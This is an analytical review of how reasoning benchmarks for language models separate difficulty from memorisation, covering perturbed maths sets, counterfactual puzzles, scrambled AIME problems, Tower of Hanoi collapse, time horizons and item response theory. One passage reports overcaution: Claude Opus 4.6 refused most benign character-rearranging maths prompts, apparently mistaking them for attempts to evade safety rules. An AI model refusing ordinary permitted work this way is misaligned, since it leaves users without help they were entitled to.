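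The strongest evidence in GSM-Symbolic comes from training Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one extra clause (P1), using 50 templates that weren't in the test. The model's accuracy rose slightly on P1 and fell on problems with two extra clauses (P2). The P2 problems were the same before and after training, so their difficulty can't explain the fall. The model seems to have learned a routine for P1 problems and applied it where it didn't fit. However, this is a single result from a small model, and it doesn't support the broader suggestion that more training data won't improve reasoning.

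### When the old method stops working

Extra clauses usually leave much of the original method usable, but the hard variants in *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) do not. Twelve doctoral students wrote two variants of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. A simple perturbation changes something inessential, usually a number, so the original method still works. A hard perturbation is a similarly small edit, but the original method fails and the solver needs a harder one. For example, the edit might raise the degree of a polynomial or remove a symmetry that made the problem tractable.

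Both kinds of edit change the answer, so a model can't score by repeating a memorised answer. A second annotator checked each answer, and the researchers reviewed every problem on which o1-mini's answer differed from the key. The edits were small enough that a program comparing texts by meaning almost always matched a hard variant to its own original. The models were not allowed to use code, because a brute-force search would have solved many of the problems.

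The table shows six of the 18 models, all from early 2025 or before. Accuracy is in percent, and the last column gives the fall in log-odds from the originals to the hard variants.

| Model | Original | Simple | Hard | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 | 1.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 | 1.1 |
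| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 | 1.6 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 1.5 |

The study's headline drops, 16.5 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini, are from the simple variants to the hard ones. The drops from the original questions to the hard variants are 15.8 and 14.3 points.

Most models scored only slightly lower on the simple variants than on the original problems, and the drops came mainly from problems in MATH's training set, which developers are free to train on. MetaMath solved 32.3% of the original training problems but only 7.3% of their simple variants. On the test problems, it solved 5.2% of the originals and 7.8% of the variants. If the new numbers had made the problems harder, its scores would have dropped on both sets, so it had evidently memorized something about the training problems.

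The hard variants lowered the scores of all 18 models, by between 0.6 and 1.6 in log-odds, and strong models did not fall consistently less than weak ones. A set of problems that was simply harder would produce the same pattern. The annotators also set out to write harder problems, since a hard perturbation is defined as one that calls for harder problem-solving skills. Huang and colleagues interpret the scores as a sign that the set is more difficult.

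#### Telling reuse from plain failure

Huang and colleagues read a model's wrong solutions to find out how often it was reusing the old method. They focused on problems where the model failed the hard variant but solved the original or the simple variant, so that they could compare the wrong solution with a correct, easier one. Some errors were ordinary, such as faulty algebra, missed cases or gaps in knowledge. In others, the model reasoned as if the original conditions still held.

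In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, picked at random, give presentations. The task is to find the chance that the three sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three present in a set order, and the first and third must each sit next to the second. The answer is now 1/36, because only two of the six possible seating orders put the second presenter in the middle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes required only that all three sit together and answered 1/12. It was right in half of 20 attempts, and Huang and colleagues attribute 30% of its mistakes to this confusion.

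Another variant has a harder equation and requires only the smallest whole-number solution, whereas the original required all of them. The answer is 10, but o1-mini sometimes gave both 10 and 13. It had solved the equation correctly but answered the original question. Picking the smaller of two numbers is trivial, so this error fits Huang and colleagues' account of memorisation better than it fits a lack of skill.

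From 20 inspected errors per model, they estimate that this kind of memorisation caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Because the samples are small, the 95% intervals run from about 22% to 61% for o1-mini and from 11% to 47% for Claude, so the study doesn't show which model made such errors more often. The classification also depends on judgement, because the old method often appeared alongside other mistakes.

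Even if the estimates are accurate, difficulty accounts for part of the drop. o1-mini failed 21.5% of the hard variants, and 40% of those failures amount to 8.6 percentage points. If it had solved those problems instead, it would have scored about 87%, still seven points below its score on the originals. By the same calculation, these errors don't account for about ten of the 26 points Claude lost.

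Literal recitation was rare. Huang and colleagues found that, for all but three models, less than a tenth of the wrong answers to hard variants were the correct answers to the original problems. They found only one pair of problems to which a model gave the same response.

Huang and colleagues also tried putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt as a worked example. This helped nearly all the models on the simple variants. On the hard variants, the example corrected many wrong answers but also caused many new errors, and most models gained less than five points overall. They attribute the new errors to the example misleading the models. Some may come from run-to-run randomness, which could be measured by repeating each problem without the example.

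Testing models on unfamiliar problems that are as difficult as the hard variants would help to separate the ability to solve hard problems from the ability to notice that a familiar method no longer works, because models would have no familiar method to reuse. If they scored the same on both sets, difficulty would explain the drop. If they did worse on the hard variants, the resemblance to the original problems would be misleading them.

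### Difficulty reported as a lack of robustness

*RIDE* describes a program that rewrites questions to make them harder. The researchers gave 2,000 difficult mathematics questions to 35 language models and estimated each question's difficulty by fitting the item response curve to the results. They then trained a ranker to predict which of two questions is harder. It scored about 72% on the usual measure of ranking accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Finally, they trained a version of Qwen3-8B to rewrite questions, rewarding it when the ranker rated the new version harder and GPT-5-mini judged it correct.

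The study applied its rewriter, which was trained to produce harder questions, to 40 questions from AMC, an American school mathematics competition, and 30 from AIME, a harder one. GPT-5 filtered out faulty rewrites and people checked the answers. The study reports each model's drop in score as a share of its original score and treats a smaller drop as greater robustness. The average drop across 23 models and both sets was 21.73%, or about nine percentage points. But harder questions should lower scores even for models that are perfectly robust.

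Counting the AIME questions shows how little evidence some of the percentages rest on.

| Model | Original questions solved, of 30 | Rewritten questions solved, of 30 | Reported loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28 | 26 | 7.14 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3 | 1 | 66.70 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 5 | 1 | 80.02 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9 | 1 | 88.90 |

GPT-5 and GPT-3.5 each solved two fewer questions, yet GPT-5 looks robust and GPT-3.5 very fragile. Qwen2.5-Math 7B fell from 16.67% to 3.33%, or from five correct answers to one. Even if it lost four questions and gained none, four changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in eight. Its drop on AMC, from 24 correct answers out of 40 to 13, is stronger evidence of a real fall but doesn't show the cause.

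*RIDE* supports its claim that fragility caused the drop by analysing rewrites that it classes as surface changes and therefore assumes are no harder for people. Far more answers to these questions went from right to wrong than from wrong to right (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹), but a harder set of questions would produce the same imbalance. The surface changes include new numbers and distracting information, which can add work for any solver, and no people attempted the questions to test the assumption.

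*RIDE*'s second defence is that the drop in accuracy would have varied more between easy, medium and hard questions if difficulty had caused it. Accuracy fell by similar amounts on easy and medium questions, 11.4 and 12.9 points, and by 18.8 points on hard ones. However, a uniform rise in difficulty would also produce similar drops here. The three groups started at 80%, 69% and 63% accuracy, and the log-odds of a correct answer fell by 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8.

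The disagreement is partly about what "robustness" means. *RIDE* defines difficulty as the chance that a model fails, which it explicitly distinguishes from how hard a person would find the question. It then treats making questions harder in this sense as a test of robustness. By that definition, every hard exam measures robustness, and a model could improve its robustness score just by learning more mathematics. One rewritten question asks how many draws are needed to see 100 marbles with 99% probability instead of 95%, and specifies which approximations to use. A model that fails it may not know those approximations.

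### Altered alphabets and the cost of counting

A change can also keep the main idea of a task but require more work in another skill. Researchers have argued about this with counterfactual tasks, which change a rule that people normally take for granted. One such task is addition in base 9, where 14 + 26 = 41 because a column carries at nine instead of ten.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on ordinary and altered versions of tasks such as arithmetic, programming and spatial reasoning. The models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, which suggests that some of their skill carries over. Wu and colleagues conclude that the rest depends on behaviour specific to the ordinary versions. But most people who understand addition also find arithmetic harder in base 9, so any drop in the models' scores there should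 be compared with the drop in people's scores.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared 263 people recruited online with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on letter puzzles. In one such puzzle, a b c d becomes a b c e, and the solver has to change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m. Webb, Holyoak and Lu had earlier reported that GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of these puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell moved between two and 20 letters of the alphabet to new places, or replaced the letters with symbols, and showed the new order with each puzzle.

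On the simplest puzzles, people remained accurate with the altered alphabets while the models' accuracy fell sharply. On more complex puzzles, both did badly even with the normal alphabet, which left less room for a drop. The human results show that an altered alphabet doesn't make simple puzzles much harder for people, but it may still add work that is easy for people and hard for language models.

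Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, had made this objection to a shorter study by Lewis and Mitchell and to a similar one by Hodel and West. They argue that a solver using an unfamiliar alphabet has to count to find each letter's position in the printed list. Language models are known to count poorly. On this view, counting is an auxiliary demand, and a failure may not be evidence about the ability to see an analogy.

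They tested the objection by letting GPT-4 write and run code. Without being told to, it used the code mostly to find letters' positions, and it worked out the puzzle's rule itself. GPT-4 did much worse than people without code, but its accuracy rose to about the human level with it, and the remaining difference was not significant (p = 0.496). With code, 46% of its errors followed a reasonable alternative rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

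The experiment shows that GPT-4 could solve these puzzles with help, and memorised answers can't explain that. It is weaker evidence that counting was the obstacle, because the two conditions differed in more than the code. Without code, the researchers told GPT-4 to give only the answer. With code, they let it reason at length first and asked again whenever it didn't give a definite answer. They also used different temperature settings and tested only 120 puzzles with code, compared with 600 without it. A condition with written reasoning but no code would show how much of the improvement came from counting.

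Lewis and Mitchell's longer study, which appeared after this reply, gives evidence against the counting explanation. They asked the models directly for the letter before or after a given one in each altered alphabet, and accuracy was generally high. A simple puzzle needs only a few such lookups. If a model gets each lookup right 95% of the time and needs two, lookup errors would lower its accuracy by about ten points, which isn't a sharp fall. Still, finding a letter on request is easier than working out mid-puzzle that the lookup is needed. Webb and colleagues also used puzzles that skip a letter, which this test doesn't cover.

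The other result comes from number grids with a missing entry. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the gap from the bottom-right corner to a random position, people's accuracy stayed the same but the models' fell sharply. When they replaced the digits with symbols, neither changed much. The grids involve no new alphabet, so trouble with positions in an unfamiliar list can't easily explain this pattern. It looks more like the models depend on the usual layout, although a gap in the middle may also be harder to fill for a program that produces text from left to right.

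Whether the counting objection succeeds depends on the claim being tested. GPT-4's success with code supports the claim that it can find the rule behind an unfamiliar sequence, but needing code counts against the claim that it solves such puzzles reliably by itself. Lewis and Mitchell tested the second claim, using simple prompts and no written reasoning, and left tests of models trained specifically to reason for later work.

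Webb and colleagues connect their argument to Hu and Frank's *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024). Suppose, for example, that a small and a large model both identify the right analogy 80% of the time, but the small one finds the letters correctly in 70% of puzzles and the large one in 98%. The small model would score 56% and the large one 78%. Someone comparing only these scores would wrongly conclude that the large model was better at analogies.

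### Problems that the model has to decode

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled the text of AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. They describe the changes as keeping difficulty constant and as trivial for a person to reverse with pen and paper. But for most of the changes, they instruct the model to restore the original text before solving the problem, which adds work.

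| What the solver has to do first | Transformations |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond reading | "Not not" inserted before numbers and adjectives |
| Look up replaced terms | Opposites; terms wrapped in meaningless labels |
| Select or reorder whole lines or sentences | Two problems alternating line by line; sentences in reverse order |
| Put words back in order | Two problems alternating word by word; words in reverse order |
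| Put characters back in order | Two problems alternating character by character; letters reversed within words; zigzag cipher; text around a rectangle; text snaking across or down a grid |

Twelve of the thirteen variants come with a decoding rule or a list of substitutions. The exception is the double negation, which has nothing to decode. A reader could probably follow a problem with its sentences reversed without restoring it, but for the six variants in the last row, the model has to rebuild much of the text to recover the question. Accuracy on those six is the chance of decoding the text correctly multiplied by the chance of solving the decoded problem.

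Even a small error rate per character matters when a problem has hundreds of characters. A model that puts each character of a 300-character problem in the right place with probability 0.999 restores the whole text 74% of the time. With probability 0.99, it does so only 5% of the time. A wrong letter in an ordinary word may be harmless, but a wrong digit can change the answer. Language models also process text in chunks of several characters, called tokens, so moving single characters is harder for them than for people.

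Accuracy generally fell as the variants required more decoding. All eight models did relatively well with substituted terms, but Qwen3 30B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 0% on the zigzag cipher and on problems mixed character by character. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran across the grid and 65% when it ran down. The mathematics was identical and the prompt gave the rule both times, so the 34-point gap must come from reading the grid.

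Among the commercial models, the average drop was 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini, but it reached 53% for Nemotron, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. Golikov and colleagues conclude that open-weight models have fitted their reasoning too closely to standard text. The scores show that these models can't reliably decode and solve a problem in one go, but not that they reason worse once they have decoded it. To test that, researchers could score the decoded text separately and check how often a model solves the problems it decoded correctly.

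Some failures have causes other than decoding or mathematics. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% on average because it refused most prompts that involved rearranging characters, perhaps because they resembled attempts to get around its safety rules. Golikov and colleagues limited each response to 32,000 tokens and counted responses that hit the limit as wrong. Nemotron averaged 27,000 tokens on the rectangle task and solved nothing, so it may often have hit the limit.

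In a second experiment, Golikov and colleagues removed the decoding, gave models several unaltered problems in one prompt, and scored only the last. The open-weight models did worse on that problem the more problems came before it. Neither decoding nor the problem's wording can explain this decline, so the likely cause is the long text that the models had already written. Long text may also have hurt them in the main experiment, where they had to write out a decoded problem before solving it.

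## Measuring difficulty directly

GSM-Symbolic's 5,000 variants all come from school problems that take a few steps. More variants would measure a model's accuracy at that level more precisely, but they wouldn't show how it does on harder problems. Suppose two models both solve 96% of four-step variants. The first gets each step right 99% of the time, so it would solve 67% of problems with 40 steps. The second misreads 4% of questions but makes no other mistakes in short solutions. It fails on any solution longer than 20 steps, so it would solve none of the 40-step problems.

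To measure difficulty directly, researchers need items that range from easy to hard and a scale to place them on. For the scale, they have used puzzle size, the time people take, which models succeed, and ratings of what each item requires.

### The size of a puzzle

In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, the solver moves the N − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the others back on top of it. The shortest solution therefore takes 2^N − 1 moves, which is seven for three disks and 1,023 for ten. The rules and the method are the same for any number of disks, so that number looks like a clean measure of difficulty.

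Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In Checker Jumping, two rows of checkers swap places. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A program checked every move, and any illegal move meant the attempt failed.

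Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved the small puzzles and failed almost all the large ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy collapsed at around eight disks. The models also wrote less reasoning as they neared the point of collapse, although they were mostly well below their output limits. Putting the full solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities.

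#### Output limits and impossible crossings

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blames the experimental design. Each move takes about ten tokens to write, so a 64,000-token limit has room for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk solution but not the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk one. The token limit can't explain failures at eight disks, where the 255 moves take about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models stop early by choice, citing an informal replication in which one model wrote that it would stop to keep the answer short.

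But a model that merely stopped early would leave a list of moves that was correct up to that point. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of the 1,023 moves with ten. They have since dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks.

Lawsen also asked four models to write a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle. They did so with very high accuracy, though in too few trials for a firm statistical result. This is good evidence that the models could state the method, but it doesn't show that they could carry out its 32,767 moves. They may also have seen the program many times in training, which is why Shojaee and colleagues did not allow tools.

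Lawsen's objection to River Crossing is harder to answer. With six or more pairs and a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution, yet the study counted the models' answers as failures. Shojaee and colleagues now consider only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They point out that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and that the three-pair puzzle takes 11 moves to solve.

#### Why a steady decline can look like a cliff

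Independent errors at a fixed rate per move can't explain the collapse in accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If "nearly perfect" means 95%, it made an error about once every 600 moves, and at that rate it should have solved about two thirds of the eight-disk puzzles, but it solved almost none.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that the errors are linked. Language models use a mechanism called attention to pick out the earlier tokens that matter for the next one. If the mechanism is slightly off in the same way at every token, the errors add up over a long text, and the model writes a wrong token once their sum crosses a threshold. From this they derive a formula for accuracy with two adjustable numbers, the noise rate r and the number of directions in which an error can plausibly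 go. When that number is two, the formula reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

where c is the length of the task, here the number of moves. The table sets r at 0.0001, an invented value, and compares the result with independent slips that give the same accuracy at seven disks.

| Disks | Moves | Accuracy with independent slips (%) | Accuracy with accumulating errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
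| 5 | 31 | 83 | 100 |
| 6 | 63 | 68 | 92 |
| 7 | 127 | 46 | 46 |
| 8 | 255 | 21 | 14 |
| 9 | 511 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.2 | 1 |

The last column drops sharply between six and eight disks because each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which compresses a gradual decline into a few steps along the axis. The formula contains no point at which the model stops being able to reason.

To test the idea, Raju and Netrapalli kept the number of disks at ten and asked for only the first c moves. They shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution would not work, and supplied a simple rule for which disk to move at each step. DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Gemini 2.5 still collapsed as c grew. This is good evidence that length alone can cause a collapse. The evidence for the attention mechanism is weaker, because a curve with two adjustable parameters can fit many kinds of decline,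 and a version with less strongly linked errors fitted about as well. The formula also did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all until the prompt required one fixed method.

To test whether random token sampling caused the failures, Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero. It still collapsed at eight disks, where it had scored 18.2% with sampling. This rules out unlucky draws as the main cause, but not errors in how the model ranks tokens, which happen at any temperature.

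#### One move at a time

If models fail because the text is long, they should do better when each request asks for only one move. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave the model the strategy, the disk positions and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting positions. The error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks.

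Even a small error rate would ruin a 20-disk solution, which takes 1,048,575 moves, so they repeated each request until one answer was three votes ahead. They also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)³)

When p is 0.999, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion moves, and the whole solution succeeds about 99.9% of the time, compared with practically never without voting. With voting, GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, solved the 20-disk puzzle without an error.

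The later moves of a large puzzle are therefore about as easy as those of a small one when the model knows the strategy and the current positions. With more disks, the solver must make more moves in a row without an error. A model that can't do this is unreliable on long tasks. But avoiding errors is a different ability from finding a solution, which this experiment didn't test because the prompt contained the strategy.

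*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) also split the puzzle into short stages, with ten trials per size, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed at around eight disks. They infer that the model has trouble with how the disks are arranged as well as with long answers. However, their prompts apparently gave no strategy, and nothing corrected a wrong move. Eight disks require 255 moves, and a model that got 99% of its moves right would complete them all only 8% of the time, so Gemini could fail at this size even if its single moves were quite reliable.

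#### Larger puzzles that are easier

The same study tested River Crossing on solvable puzzles only. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, and did worst with five pairs and a boat for three. The size of the boat explains why the larger puzzle was easier. With four seats, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, so every actor stays with their own agent throughout. The same two crossings repeat until everyone is over, which takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. With three seats and five pairs, no such routine exists and few sequences of crossings work, so the solver has to search for one that does.

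The number of moves therefore measures only one part of task complexity, the number of dependent steps. Lawsen points out that the solver can choose between many moves at each step in Blocks World, while the right move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule. Shojaee and colleagues agree that length can't rank different puzzles, and they use size only to compare puzzles of the same kind. The models they tested solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed the 11-move River Crossing, perhaps because examples of River Crossing are rarer in training data.

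With that restriction, size is a useful measure of difficulty because it needs no human solvers and a program can generate new puzzles at any level. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) used it on other puzzles and again found that performance dropped sharply, at a different size for each task. The paper cautions that such a drop means the model's reasoning has become unreliable, not that the model has stopped reasoning.

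### The time a task takes people

Very different tasks can be compared by how long they take people. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses this time to measure how long a task a model can complete. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), its researchers timed people with relevant expertise on programming and research tasks and ran models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours or that it can safely be left alone for that long.

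To find the horizon, researchers fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. It has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (log₂ horizon − log₂ human time)))

This is an item response curve with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon as the ability. Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. It completes a 15-minute task, which is two doublings shorter, 77% of the time, and a four-hour task, which is two doublings longer, 23% of the time. Its 80% horizon is only about 12 minutes, so someone who needs reliable work should expect it only on tasks much shorter than 60 minutes.

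Kwa and colleagues reported a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR has since enlarged the original set of 170 tasks to 228, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-analysed the public data from the larger set. Overall, the logarithm of human time predicted well how hard a task was for AI systems. But the relation had a marked kink between two and 30 minutes, so doubling human time in that range doesn't add the same difficulty as it does elsewhere.

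The time a particular task takes people can also be a misleading guide to how hard it is for a model. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that models fail at some simple spatial tasks that people do quickly, and quickly finish other tasks that would take people extremely long. Lexin Zhou and colleagues had reported in *Nature* in 2024 that the language models of the time got better at items people find hard without becoming reliable on items people find easy.

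Human completion time also combines different demands into one number. At two seconds a move, someone who knows the method needs 34 minutes to solve the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. A hard crossing puzzle with few moves might take them just as long, because they would spend most of that time searching for the solution. By this measure, the two tasks would be equally difficult, even though the Tower of Hanoi requires no search.

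The scale becomes unreliable at the top, where there are few tasks and METR has measured human times for only some of them. Timing people on these tasks is expensive because each attempt can take an expert days. METR excludes models with horizons above 16 hours from its fit, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) does the same when it projects the trend.

In a rough calculation, one more completed task can nearly double the estimated horizon. Suppose a model completes five of the eight longest tasks in a set, each of which takes people 16 hours. With a slope of 0.6, that success rate implies a horizon of 29 hours. If the model had completed six, for a success rate of 75%, the horizon would be 57 hours. In a real fit, the shorter tasks make the estimate somewhat more stable, but they can't show whether the curve keeps its shape beyond the longest task.

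For perturbed benchmarks, timing people on individual items is more practical. If people need 40 seconds for the originals and 70 seconds for the variants, the variants are probably harder, even if everyone gets both right. People's accuracy wouldn't show this difference on school arithmetic, because most adults score close to 100%.

### Difficulty from many models' answers

Results from many models are often cheaper to collect than measurements of how long people take on each item. The simplest measure of an item's difficulty is the share of models that fail it, but *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that this ignores how capable those models are. Item response theory accounts for this by estimating the items' difficulty and the models' ability together. In this example, each model attempts each item many times.

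| | Item A, success rate (%) | Item B, success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 50 | 12 |
| Stronger model | 88 | 50 |

In log-odds, the weaker model's results are 0 and −2, and the stronger model's are 2 and 0. Item B is two logits harder than item A for both models, and the stronger model is two logits ahead on both items. If the weaker model had attempted only item A and the stronger model only item B, both items would have a failure rate of 50% and look equally hard. The fitted curve avoids this mistake if both models also attempted some other items, because their results on those items show that one is stronger.

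Real results never fit together exactly, so a program starts with guesses for all the abilities and difficulties, calculates the successes they imply, and adjusts the guesses to match the data as closely as possible. The predictions depend only on the gaps between ability and difficulty, so the researchers also have to choose a zero point, for example by setting the average ability to zero.

In the one-parameter version, if every model answers every item, two items with the same failure rate always get the same difficulty, whichever models failed them. It then makes a difference which models fail an item only if the curve has a second parameter:

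chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

The parameter a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply success rises with ability. A high value means the item cleanly separates stronger models from weaker ones. A value near zero means strong models do about as well on the item as weak ones, which can be a sign of a faulty answer key.

*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) fitted this version to 1,000 open-weight models' answers to all 14,042 MMLU questions. The models' abilities ranged from −2.02 to 3.14 and the questions' difficulties from −5.00 to 7.12, so some questions were far too hard for even the best model or had a wrong answer key. As a check, the study split the models at random into two groups of 500 and estimated the difficulties separately for each group. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.992.

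The correlation shows that the estimates are repeatable for this population of models, but not that they would hold for another. Both halves came from the same public leaderboard and contained the same model families. If many of the models had trained on the same leaked questions, those questions would look easy in both halves, and the correlation would still be high.

#### The choice of models

Most studies have far fewer models. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* uses 12, chosen to cover a wide range of ability, and reports that this was enough for stable estimates. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tens or even hundreds of models can give much less precise difficulty estimates than the large samples in human testing. If n models each answer an item once, the standard error of its difficulty is roughly 2/√n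 at best. That is 0.06 logits for 1,000 models and 0.58 for 12, which is slightly more than the half-logit shift used in earlier examples.

With a small group of models, researchers can get more information from each one by running it several times, or by using the probability it assigns to the right option as well as its final choice. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* takes the second approach, although some models don't reveal these probabilities. Both methods reduce chance variation in each model's results, but neither increases the number of models or corrects for any gaps in training that they share.

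The fit also relies on assumptions that suit schoolchildren better than language models. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) mentions one, that abilities follow a normal distribution, which may not match real data. Another is that each model is a separate respondent, although several may be versions of the same one. If eight of the twelve models share a parent model that was never trained on organic chemistry, chemistry questions will look harder than they would with a more varied group.

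Contamination shifts the estimates in the opposite direction. Suppose the stronger model in the small example has memorised item B and now solves it 98% of the time. The weaker model's results still imply that B is two logits harder than A, but the stronger model's results imply that it is nearly two logits easier. The best fit to both makes B about one logit harder than A. The measured gap in difficulty has halved, although B's task complexity hasn't changed. A researcher who then used B as a control would match it with items that are too easy.

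Difficulty estimates from a single model do not help in matching items. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) shows that the difficulty fitted for one model is only that model's success rate on another scale. If a researcher estimates difficulty from the model under test, finding that the variants are harder is the same observation as the drop in its accuracy. For a difficulty-matched control, researchers have to estimate difficulty from other models, preferably ones trained on different data, or from people.

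Even then, the models in a panel can share a weakness. If every model is easily distracted by the clause about the chipped rings, the fit will give the item a higher difficulty, and the researcher may conclude that difficulty explains the drop. *RIDE*'s ranker has the same problem because it learned difficulty only from language models. Only a human control can show whether such an item is also harder for people.

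### Rating what an item demands

One can also judge what an item requires without seeing who solves it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, introduced ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a collection of benchmark items rated this way. As *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes it, a set of rubrics defines the levels of each demand, which can be a kind of thinking or knowledge. The ratings describe what a fully competent solver would need in order to answer correctly. An item's levels together make up its demand profile.

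Invented profiles for three items show what such ratings can add to a single difficulty score. The levels run from zero upwards.

| Item | Picking out relevant facts | Quantitative reasoning | Specialist knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophie's toys | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Sophie's toys, with three chipped rings | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A graduate chemistry question | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The chipped rings increase only one of the question's demands. If a model's accuracy falls on many variants of this kind, that demand is a likely cause. Long sums and missing knowledge are unlikely causes, because the variants require the same arithmetic and knowledge as the original questions.

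Language models rate the items because rating thousands of them by hand on many scales would be slow. Lexin Zhou and colleagues compared the ratings of different annotators. That comparison is essential, although two similar models can agree because they miss the same ambiguity. As in a human audit, annotators shouldn't be told which items are variants.

To describe a model's ability on one scale, researchers group the items by level and plot the success rate at each level. The model's ability is the level where the success rate falls to 50%. A model might reach level 4 in quantitative reasoning but only level 2 in chemistry. This works only if the items' other demands stay low. If all the items that need advanced mathematics also need rare knowledge, a model without that knowledge will seem bad at mathematics.

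The profiles can also be used by an assessor, a separate program that estimates a model's chance of success on a new item before the model answers. The assessor learns from the demand levels of items the model has already attempted. *General Scales* examines how well such assessors predict performance and how well calibrated they are. In a well-calibrated assessor, the model succeeds on about 70% of the items that the assessor gives a 70% chance of success.

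An assessor can be perfectly calibrated by predicting the model's average accuracy for every item, but those predictions are useless for choosing between items. To be useful for that, it must also give higher chances of success to the items the model goes on to solve. New items from familiar benchmarks are an easier test than new benchmarks, because the assessor can learn that the model does badly on a particular exam without learning why. A claim about harder problems needs testing on new benchmarks, ideally with difficulty levels higher than any in the training items.

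The ratings describe the item, so unlike difficulties estimated from models' answers, they stay the same when better models appear or an answer leaks. This is a large advantage, but the ratings can miss what makes an item hard for a particular solver. Under a rubric based on a competent reader, Golikov and colleagues' zigzag cipher might count as a small extra demand, but it reduced some models' accuracy to zero. Broad levels also hide small differences. Two-digit and three-digit sums may well share a level, although Długosz and colleagues found that larger numbers noticeably lowered the accuracy of some small models.

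### When hard problems become easy

FrontierMath shows how quickly difficulty for models can change while the tasks stay much the same. It is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research institute Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. In the table, the later scores on the original set come from Epoch AI, and those on the corrected set come from OpenAI.

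| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in July 2025 | Original | About 5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Corrected | 73.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Corrected | 87.8 |
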